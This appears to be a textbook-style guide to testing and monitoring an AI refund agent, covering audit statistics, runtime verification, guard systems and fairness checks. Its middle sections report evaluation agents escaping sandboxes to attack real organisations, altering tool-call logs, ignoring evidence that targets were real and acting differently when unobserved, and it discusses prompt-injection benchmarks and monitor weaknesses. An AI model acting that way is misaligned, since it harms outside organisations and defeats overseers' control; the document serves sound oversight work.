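The shop needs 299 cases without an error to support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass all 299 with probability 0.99<sup>299</sup>, or 4.95%, and an agent with a higher error rate would be less likely to pass. With 298 cases, the probability for an agent at exactly 1% is slightly above 5%. The 95% confidence level does not mean that an agent has a 95% chance of meeting R2 if it passes.

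Even a good agent can fail this test. An agent that makes errors in 0.5% of cases comfortably meets R2, but has only a 22% chance of deciding 299 claims without a mistake. The shop could allow one error if it chose this rule in advance and tested 473 cases. It must not test 299 cases, see one error and then add cases until the result looks acceptable.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If the shop tries ten versions of the agent, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass, even if each version is tested on fresh cases. The report on the release test should therefore list every version tested. If developers have already used the test cases to improve the agent, this calculation no longer applies.

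The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose 5% of real claims concern orders sent in several parcels, the test contains no such orders, and the agent gets 30% of them wrong. These claims alone produce an overall error rate of 1.5%, so the agent violates R2 even if it decides every other claim correctly. Drawing test cases at random from recent claims helps, but the sample won't include claims about a product that the shop will start selling next month.

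Employees also have to recognise the errors. If they detect only half of the wrong decisions, 299 cases without a detected error support only the conclusion that the true error rate is below 2%. The shop could reduce the risk of missed errors by having two people investigate each test claim before they see the agent's answer.

### Adversarial testing

Testers can estimate how often an agent fails from a random sample, but the sample may contain no examples of a rare and serious failure, so adversarial testers search for failures directly. For R1, they could give the agent an approval for a different order, an approval that arrives after payment, or a message from a customer who falsely claims that a manager has agreed. One payment in such a test is enough to block the release, but it doesn't show how often the agent would make that mistake with real customers.

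Testers should also include tasks that the agent cannot complete within its authority. For example, they could switch off the approval tool and give the agent a valid claim for €340. The agent should hold the claim and report the problem. Incidents in 2026 showed how badly agents can behave when they cannot finish a task by permitted means.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The testers wrongly assumed that the sandboxes kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI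 models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected server rebuilt, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, a security alert about unusual account activity led staff to the agents.

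OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved its monitors after studying the incident.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environments had left the environments connected. In one incident, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the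 intrusions when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

Anthropic had recorded the evidence but had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Its July search also missed some relevant transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

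Impossible tasks contributed to the incidents at both companies. OpenAI's test included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In some of Anthropic's tests, the models could not reach their intended target and looked for another.

The incidents show that the testers relied on isolation without checking it well enough. They do not show how often similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because these models were running without the safeguards that the companies apply to their public products. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state what the model may not do, and monitor each run with the power to end it. The refund shop can do the same on a smaller scale. Before testing its agent, it should confirm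 that the test version cannot reach the real payment service.

### Behaviour audits and their limits

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a fuller audit, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

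The auditors read the models' recorded reasoning and actions, asked follow-up questions, and examined activity inside the models. They also restarted runs from chosen points after changing the evidence shown to the model. If a model attacks only because it believes that its target is simulated, clearer evidence that the target is real should make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the auditors added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

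Each method has weaknesses. A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told outside observers would not see its answers. The auditors described their evidence from inside the models as weak.

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result does not show what they would do if they believed the target was real.

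Models that recognise tests make this problem more general. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed findings. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. In another, on openly available reasoning models, such changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. Some models may also behave more safely when they recognise a test without mentioning that they have recognised it, so searching their written reasoning would not reveal this.

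The shop can reduce the difference between testing and use by running the agent on live claims while employees make the decisions that take effect. The agent then receives the same messages and orders as it would after release, and the shop can compare the agent's decisions with the employees'. The shop still has to use a substitute for the payment tool, which may give the agent a clue that it is being tested.

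Auditors should also test the complete system that customers will use. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in its hacking test more than a hundredfold. The shop therefore needs to repeat its tests when it changes the agent's instructions or tools, even if the underlying model stays the same.

### The decision to release

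Whoever decides on release has to judge a particular use of the system. Konrad and colleagues argue that a model's performance varies too much between similar tasks for a general approval to make sense. The shop might approve the agent for clothing returns under €200 but not let it decide claims about damaged electronics.

Konrad and colleagues propose checking six conditions. The organisation must have defined the permitted use, arranged independent checks of the outputs, planned monitoring, named an accountable party, given affected people a way to appeal, and prepared to withdraw the system. Each condition *v*<sub>*i*</sub> scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

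VC<sub>min</sub> = min(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>6</sub>)

If any condition is missing, the score is 0, however good the test results are. For example, if the shop has no plan for withdrawing the agent, the agent stays out of use. A score of 1 only allows the organisation to consider release, since somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has yet shown that systems approved in this way cause less harm, but the rule is still useful as a checklist because it prevents a high test score from hiding a missing condition.

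The plan for withdrawal should state what would trigger it, who decides and how quickly they must act. For instance, the shop could suspend the agent after one confirmed violation of R1, or if a random sample suggests that more than 1% of decisions are wrong. Managers should agree on these triggers before release, when they are not yet under pressure to keep the service running.

### Records and controls to build in

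Developers must plan now for the records that later oversight will need. Gaps in the records made the investigation of OpenAI's agents harder. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts with approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct the order of events. Many transcripts were missing small parts. About 7% contained tool calls whose records the agents had altered, although the investigators found only small, obvious experiments. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI models to analyse it, and those models made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

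The shop should therefore have the payment service and the approval tool write their own logs, in a place the agent cannot change. Each entry needs the exact time, the claim and order numbers, the action and its result, and the version of the agent, including its instructions. Every log must use the same number for a given order. Otherwise, a monitor for R1 could detect that an employee approved something and that the agent paid somebody, but could not determine whether the approval was for that payment.

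An approval record should also identify the employee and preserve what the tool showed them, so that the shop can check whether the tool displayed the wrong order. For R3, the shop needs a lawful way to link decisions to the two customer groups so that it can compare the groups later.

The shop should also keep a working copy of each released version under restricted access. Anthropic's auditors could restart their models with different evidence, but Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model in OpenAI's incident because OpenAI had deactivated it.

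Finally, the agent needs a stop control that works without its cooperation. The payment service can provide one by rejecting all requests from the agent's account. Before release, the shop should try this while claims are in progress and check that no payment goes out twice when service resumes. It should also decide who may approve a restart and make sure that someone on every shift has the authority to use the control. OpenAI introduced rules of this kind after its tests resumed in July with the underlying problem unresolved.

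## Monitoring rules about sequences of events

R1 depends on the sequence of events. A refund of €340 meets R1 if an employee approved the order first and violates it otherwise, so nobody can tell from the payment alone whether the rule was met. A monitor for R1 therefore has to store information about earlier events. Engineers build such monitors with run-time verification, which checks one run of a system against a precise rule, either during the run or afterwards from a recording.

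In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart contrast run-time verification with model checking, which examines every run that a model of the system permits. Run-time verification needs no such model, so the shop can use it on an AI agent whose inner workings nobody understands, but it finds violations only in the runs that somebody monitors.

### From events to a verdict

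The shop starts by choosing the events that matter. R1 needs two:

- approved(*o*): an employee approves order *o*.
- refund(*o*, *a*): the agent pays *a* euros on order *o*.

Each event needs a trustworthy source. An agent's claim that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval, as Ferrando points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026). The shop should therefore read approvals from the approval tool's log.

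Software also has to recognise the events in the raw log, which is easy to get wrong. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) classified tool calls by searching the tools' names for keywords. The keyword "ack", meant for tools that acknowledge something, also matched tools with "slack" in their names. The software counted 595 such calls as approvals and then raised no alarm about anything later in the same runs. The rules were correct, so rereading them would not have revealed the mistake.

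Next, the shop writes the rule in temporal logic:

□ ∀*o* ∀*a* ((refund(*o*, *a*) ∧ *a* > 200) → ◆ approved(*o*))

The symbol □ means "at every point in the trace", ∀ means "for every", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier point". The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent pays more than €200 on an order, somebody has already approved that order. Because ◆ includes the present, a payment approved only afterwards would pass the check if the log recorded both events as simultaneous, so the log must record them in order.

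The monitor for this formula stores a set of approved orders. When an employee approves an order, the monitor adds it to the set. When the agent pays more than €200, the monitor looks for the order in the set and reports a violation if it is missing. Here it is on a trace of five events:

| Event | Stored orders afterwards | Check | Verdict on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent pays €80 on order 6040 | None | The amount is too small for R1 to apply | Not yet decided |
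| 2. An employee approves order 5512 | 5512 | None needed | Not yet decided |
| 3. The agent pays €340 on order 5512 | 5512 | The order is in the set | Not yet decided |
| 4. An employee approves order 5530 | 5512, 5530 | None needed | Not yet decided |
| 5. The agent pays €260 on order 5521 | 5512, 5530 | The order is not in the set | Violated |

If an employee approves order 5521 a minute later, the verdict remains "violated", because R1 requires the approval to come first.

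The example also shows a gap in R1. After event 3, the agent could pay another €340 on order 5512, and the monitor would find the old approval and raise no alarm. If the shop wants each approval to cover only one payment, it has to change the rule, and the monitor has to remove an order from the set after the agent pays.

A monitor like this needs little computing power because it doesn't keep the whole trace. MonPoly, the monitoring program that Kekatos and colleagues used, processed at least 52,000 events a second in their tests. If each claim at the shop produced ten events, MonPoly could check a day's 100,000 events in about two seconds.

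### Building a monitor automatically

Programs can build the monitor from the formula, so engineers don't have to write each one by hand. Bauer and colleagues give a procedure for rules over a fixed list of conditions, without data such as order numbers:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a network of states connected by events, that accepts exactly the endless runs in which the rule holds. Build a second automaton for the runs in which the rule fails.
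2. In each automaton, mark the states from which at least one accepted continuation is still possible.
3. Feed the events so far to both. If the first automaton cannot be in a marked state, the rule can no longer hold, and the verdict is "violated". If the second cannot be in one, the rule can no longer fail, and the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet decided".
4. Merge the two automata into the smallest machine that gives the same verdicts.

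Their example is a C++ program that must not start a new thread, a parallel strand of work, before it finishes initialising. The resulting monitor has three states, one for each verdict. It begins in "not yet decided" and moves to "satisfied" if initialisation finishes first, or to "violated" if a thread starts first.

R1 has the same structure for a single order, with approval replacing initialisation and a large refund replacing the thread. The verdict for order 5512 becomes "satisfied" as soon as the employee approves it, before the agent pays, because nothing the agent does afterwards can break the rule for that order. A monitor for all orders can run one such machine per order, which is equivalent to storing the set in the table.

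Monitors built this way report a violation as soon as an event makes it certain. In the worst case, their size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of commonly used rules, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

### What a finite trace can settle

The verdict on R1 as a whole never becomes "satisfied" while the agent is in use, because the next refund could always violate it. Bauer and colleagues explain this with good and bad prefixes, a prefix being the part of a run that has happened so far. A prefix is bad if the rule fails however the run continues, and good if the rule holds however the run continues. All other prefixes are undecided. Applied to rules the shop might write, these definitions give four different results:

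| Rule | Can a finite trace refute it? | Can a finite trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| An approval precedes every refund above €200 | Yes, with one unapproved refund | No, because another refund may follow |
| An employee inspects the agent's work at some point | No, because the inspection may still come | Yes, with one inspection |
| The agent makes no large refund on order 5512 until an employee approves it | Yes | Yes |
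| After every refund, the agent eventually sends a confirmation | No | No |

A monitor for the last rule would report "not yet decided" forever, as it would for a requirement to pay every valid claim "eventually". Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no further events can lead to a verdict. They also reject the popular belief that monitoring suits only rules like the one in the first row.

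The shop could define an end to the run instead of adding a deadline to the last rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this in ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against rules. When a session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything it still has to do, and anything the agent leaves undone counts as a violation.

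In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split "not yet decided" into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied". ContrAgent uses this distinction to record whether the rule would fail or hold if the run stopped now. At the shop, a refund without a confirmation would make the last rule "possibly violated", so an employee could look into it before the end of the day.

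### When some events are missing

A standard monitor treats an event as not having happened if it is missing from the trace. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this can cause a false alarm. In the paper's simulation, a rover inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule forbids it to abandon its mission unless it detects gamma radiation. The rover detects gamma radiation and returns to base, as it should, but the monitor receives only the return, so a standard monitor wrongly reports a violation.

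Ferrando and Malvone's monitor records each fact as true, false or unknown. If it cannot distinguish gamma radiation from other kinds, it records the kind as unknown and does not report a violation. It can also report that the missing information makes a verdict impossible, or that only one of the two definite verdicts, "satisfied" or "violated", is still possible. Ferrando and Malvone prove that whenever their monitor reports a definite verdict, a monitor with complete information would report the same one. However, their monitor reaches a definite verdict less often.

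The shop could use the same approach when approvals reach the log late. Until the approval log is up to date, the monitor would treat a missing approval as unknown. If the approval still hasn't appeared when the log catches up, the verdict would become "violated".

Ferrando gives a general test for whether a monitor receives enough information. Let obs(*τ*) be what the monitor receives from a trace *τ*, and let *b*(*τ*) be the correct answer for that trace. For any two traces *τ* and *τ*′ that could occur, the following must hold:

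obs(*τ*) = obs(*τ*′) ⇒ *b*(*τ*) = *b*(*τ*′)

If two traces give the monitor the same input but need different answers, no monitor can be right about both.

Ferrando demonstrated this with a workflow that may send a report about an incident only after somebody has approved that incident. The test contained six unsafe requests and two safe ones, and two monitors with complete information handled all eight correctly. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the approval monitor's input, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report another. When the monitor no longer received the approvals, it blocked both safe reports. These cases are small and scripted, so they show how such errors arise but not how common they are.

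Filtering can also make a monitor misjudge how long ago an event happened. Suppose an approval counts only if it occurred within the last six events. If the monitor discards routine events to save work, an old approval appears more recent and may wrongly count. If one tool call changes several things at once and the software records each change as a separate event, a recent approval appears older and may wrongly be rejected. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, warn that recording the changes separately gradually shifts every time limit without producing an error message, so they give all the effects of one call the same timestamp.

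### Checking afterwards or blocking beforehand

The shop can run its monitor over the day's log each night, or place it between the agent and the payment service and hold each refund until the check finishes. Both setups can use the same rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for rules that a finite trace can show to be broken, replaying the log finds a violation exactly when the live check would have found one, provided that the rule's assumptions about the environment hold.

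A nightly check cannot recover money already paid out, but it can use records that arrive late, and a mistake in the monitor doesn't delay customers. After changing a rule, the shop can also replay old logs to see how many alarms the new version would have raised.

Blocking is reliable only under certain conditions, which Ferrando sets out in a proof. For R1, they would be as follows:

- Every refund goes through the check. If employees can also make the agent issue refunds through an old administration page, the check does not cover those.
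- The system handles one refund at a time. Suppose each approval covers a single payment, and the agent requests the same €340 refund twice at almost the same moment. If both checks finish before either payment, both find the approval and the customer receives €680.
- The check rejects every refund that would break the rule.
- A rejected refund stays unpaid, and so does one that the monitor could not check because it crashed or ran out of time.

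The last condition means that a broken monitor stops all large refunds. If the shop lets refunds through in that case, customers don't have to wait, but R1 loses its protection.

A blocking monitor also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the agent tries to pay €260 without approval and the monitor blocks it. Auditors may want to know about the attempt, but no money has moved. If the monitor stays in the "violated" state and blocks every request while in that state, it will reject all later refunds, including approved ones. Ferrando recommends checking whether the current request is permitted given the completed actions, and recording failed attempts separately. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be a mistake, because it would also erase earlier approvals.

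Blocking one action doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task properly. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents often found another unsafe route. By contrast, in simulated missions by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, four in five runs in which the monitor refused an action still ended in an outcome that complied with the rules. The studies used different agents and tasks, so it's unclear why the results differ. An organisation that introduces blocking should therefore measure completed tasks as well as blocked actions.

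### Rule systems for AI agents

Several systems apply these ideas to language-model agents. In AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the shop, the trigger could be a call to the refund tool, the condition could be an amount above €200 without a recorded approval, and the response could be to stop the call.

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues mentioned earlier, intervenes while the model is still writing a tool call. It translates the rules, the trace and the proposed call into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checks whether the run could still comply with the rules after that call. If not, Agent-C makes the model write a different call. With openly available models, it can go back and replace a single part of the call, such as the account number. It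 cannot access the internal probabilities of commercial models, so it rejects their call and requests another.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. There were 115 retail tasks, and the researchers added 17 in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules, for example by asking for details of somebody else's order. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard (which uses a second language model as the judge), and an agent without safeguards. The results below are for the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model.

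| System | Ordinary tasks without a rule violation | Ordinary tasks completed without a violation | Adversarial tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| No safeguards | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |

The 100% follows from Agent-C's design, because it releases only calls that comply with its rules. The second column is more informative, since it shows that the agent also completed more tasks. On 50 airline tasks with the same model, however, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%, although it also allowed more violations. Kamath and colleagues, who developed Agent-C, wrote AgentSpec's rules for the comparison themselves, so AgentSpec's developers might have achieved better results.

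Stronger models broke fewer rules without safeguards but still benefited from Agent-C. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks but caused harm in 5 of the 17 adversarial ones. With Agent-C, it caused no harm in the adversarial tasks and completed 80.5% of the ordinary ones, up from 76.5%. The checks lengthened the average ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

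Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which measures whether agents follow written procedures in seven settings, including a bank and a hospital. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each setting. The procedures forbade some of the tasks.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
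| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions and the second model prevented most forbidden actions but also blocked much of the agent's legitimate work. How well the instructions worked depended on the agent's ability to follow them. With a weaker version of Gemini, the instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

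These conditions favour ContrAgent, because the researchers derived its rules from the same procedures that the benchmark uses. An organisation that misunderstands its own policy would get worse results. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

### Five generic rules on recorded attacks

Writing rules for each application takes work, so it would be useful if a few general rules could protect many different agents. Kekatos and colleagues tested this idea. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

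- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection, such as a lock
- paying or transferring money
- sending or sharing information outside
- operating a device or changing its settings

They applied the rules to recorded runs from existing collections of attacks. AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The main analysis used runs by the model GPT-4o without any defence. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful action. Since no agent ran during the study, the results show what the rules would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted.

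The rules flagged the harmful final action in 347 of the STAC chains (71.8%). In AgentDojo, they flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Because there were so few harmless runs, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules could help people choose which runs to review but are too imprecise to block actions automatically.

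The problem is clearest in the banking runs, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs. Both attackers and ordinary customers want the agent to transfer money. In the travel runs, where the agent seldom pays or sends anything, the rules flagged only 16.5% of attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. In 17.7%, the first alarm came at the harmful call, so a monitor that checks calls before they take effect could still have blocked it. The rules never raised an alarm in the remaining 29.9%.

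The imprecision came from missing information, not from the logic. Four monitoring programs, one of them with a computer-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything, and none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. A rule that forbids transfers without approval therefore raises an alarm at every transfer, and a simple list of risky actions would have produced the same alarms.

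STAC includes conversations with several user messages, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, where the agent has to ask the customer before changing anything, and found permission before the change in 52.5% of them, so approvals are not inherently hard to record. They could not measure detection on these runs because τ-bench doesn't label attacks.

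The recorded attacks also lack timestamps and preserve only the order of events, so they can't be used to check any requirement with a time limit, such as one that consent to share data expires after 24 hours. On logs that the researchers wrote themselves, MonPoly correctly accepted sharing 12 hours after consent and flagged it after 48 hours.

A more specific rule worked better where the recordings did contain useful history. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about payments with one that flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. In the banking runs, this reduced alarms on harmless runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures are lower than those for all five rules together because they cover a single rule. GPT-4o had only 25 harmless banking runs, but across 700 from many models, every changed verdict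 removed a false alarm.

More context can improve precision further. When Xiao and colleagues replayed GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, ContrAgent reduced the success rate of the main attack from 47.7% to 11.1% and blocked only one harmless task that the agent would otherwise have completed. However, they took each task's list of legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real shop has no such list. Most of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no harmful tool call. Some only made the agent give a misleading answer, which a monitor can catch only by judging what the text means.

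### What a trace should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have twelve fields. The right-hand column below applies them to the refund shop.

| Fields | What they record | What the shop could check |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | When the event happened | Whether an approval is too old to count |
| actor, session_id | Who acted, and in which session | Whether an employee gave the approval |
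| tool, action, object, recipient | What the actor did, to what and for whom | Whether the approval and the payment concern the same order |
| approval_id | Which approval covers the action | Whether the agent has used one approval for two refunds |
| source, trust_domain | Where information came from, and how far to trust it | Whether the account number came from the shop's records or from a message |
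| state_before, state_after | The situation before and after the action | Whether the shop had already refunded the order |

The software that runs the agent has this information whenever the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. The shop would also have to record the amount of each refund, because checking R1 requires it and the proposal does not list it as a separate field. Kekatos and colleagues have not tested the whole format on real attacks, because existing collections of attacks lack several of the fields.

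Adding a field helps only if the event it records can happen during the work. If the agent never pauses to ask for approval, the approval field will stay empty, as it would in AgentDojo. The shop also has to protect the trace from tampering by the agent and outsiders, since anyone who can alter it can change the monitor's verdict.

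## Monitoring error rates, fairness and changes in the data

R2 and R3, unlike R1, set limits on rates, so a monitor has to estimate those rates from many claims. It also needs the correct decision for each claim it counts. The agent's trace doesn't contain that decision, so employees have to investigate the claims.

### Estimating the error rate from an audit sample

Suppose employees thoroughly investigate a random sample of 1,000 of the week's 70,000 claims and find 15 wrong decisions. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, but another random sample might have contained 10 errors or 20. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 2.5%. If the shop repeated this procedure many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate. This interval includes R2's limit of 1%, so the audit doesn't show whether the agent met R2.

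A larger sample could settle the question. With 30 errors in 2,000 claims, the interval would be about 1.05% to 2.1%, and the shop could report a violation. But if each investigation takes ten minutes, 2,000 would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one employee.

Random audits are especially important when an AI system replaces the people who used to notice errors. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses AI tools that report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals that use these tools lose their usual discrepancy audits, so the article suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classed as normal. Staff incident reports would probably not be enough, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

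The shop may want to audit some kinds of claims more often than others. Suppose the agent refuses 10,000 claims in a week and pays 60,000, and employees audit 10% of the refusals and 1% of the payments. They find 20 wrong refusals and 2 wrong payments. Each wrong refusal in the sample represents 10 that week, and each wrong payment represents 100, so the estimate is 200 + 200 = 400 errors, or 0.57%. Dividing the 22 errors by the 1,600 audited claims would give 1.4% and wrongly suggest a violation. The weighted estimate is uncertain, since three more wrong payments in the sample would raise it to 700 errors.

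An audit sample is biased if employees leave out claims that are hard to investigate. Suppose 10% of claims lack a courier's receipt, and the agent decides 8% of these wrongly but 0.5% of the others. The overall error rate is 1.25%, which violates R2. If employees skip every claim without a receipt, their estimate will approach 0.5% as the sample grows, and the shop will become more confident in the wrong number. Software should therefore select the claims at random after the agent has decided them, and employees should report how many they could not settle.

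### Checking every day without accumulating false alarms

Managers will want to check the figures more than once, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 1%, so it meets R2, and each day's check of a fresh sample has a 2.5% chance of wrongly indicating a violation. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.975<sup>30</sup>, or 53%. A manager who checks daily and stops the agent at the first bad result will therefore often stop an agent that meets the requirement.

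Adding each day's claims to one growing sample slows this accumulation but does not prevent it. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that a monitor with a fixed chance of error at each check will almost surely make an error at some point if it runs forever.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals that is valid over an unlimited period. With a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that all the intervals contain the true rate is at least 95%, whereas an ordinary 95% interval guarantees this only for each look taken separately. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an analyst can then use the data to decide when to stop without losing control of the false alarm rate.

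One simple confidence sequence works as follows. After *n* randomly chosen claims with *k* errors, the interval contains every error rate *p* for which

(*n* + 1) × B(*k*; *n*, *p*) > 0.05

where B(*k*; *n*, *p*) is the probability of finding exactly *k* errors in *n* claims if the true rate is *p*. For 15 errors in 1,000 claims and a rate of 1%, B is 0.0345 and the product is 34.6, so 1% stays in the interval. For a rate of 4%, the product is only 0.003, so the interval excludes it. Repeating the calculation for other rates gives an interval of about 0.45% to 3.5%, compared with 0.9% to 2.5% for a single look.

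The formula is equivalent to a betting game. A person who doubts that the error rate is *p* makes a series of bets on the audit results, at odds that are fair if *p* is the true rate. In that case, the chance that they ever multiply their starting stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes *p* once they have done so.

Real violations take longer to confirm with wider intervals. If the shop had fixed its sample size in advance, 24 errors in 1,600 claims (1.5%) would be enough to show that the error rate exceeds 1%. With this confidence sequence and the same observed error rate, the shop needs about 8,000 claims. A sequence designed for error rates near 1% would need fewer.

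R2 applies to each week separately, so the shop also has to start a new sequence every Monday. At the 95% level, it could expect an interval to miss the true rate in up to two or three weeks a year. Using a 99.9% level each week would reduce the chance of any such miss in a year to about 5%, but would make the intervals even wider.

### Comparing customer groups

R3 compares how often the agent refuses valid claims in two groups. Researchers call this kind of requirement equal opportunity. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for it and for other measures of group fairness, using the example of a bank that should lend equally often to creditworthy applicants from two groups.

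For R3, their method would pair each valid claim from group A with one from group B. The monitor records 1 if the agent refused only the claim from A, −1 if it refused only the claim from B, and 0 otherwise. The average estimates the difference between the two groups' refusal rates, and the monitor adds a margin of error. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% margin is ±8.6 percentage points if the result is checked only once and ±18.9 points if the guarantee must hold across all checks.

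These margins are far too wide for a limit of two points because they have to hold whatever the refusal rates are. If the agent refuses 3% of valid claims in one group and 6% in the other, a conventional approximate interval needs about 3,300 valid claims per group to show, in a single look, that the difference exceeds two points. Henzinger and colleagues' formula for a single look needs about 74,000 pairs.

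Error rates are hard to estimate precisely for small groups, whatever the method. Suppose an audit of 1,000 claims includes only 80 valid claims from the smaller group, and the agent refused 4 of them. The estimated refusal rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 12%. The shop can narrow the interval by auditing more claims from the smaller group, or by combining several weeks of data if it accepts a later result.

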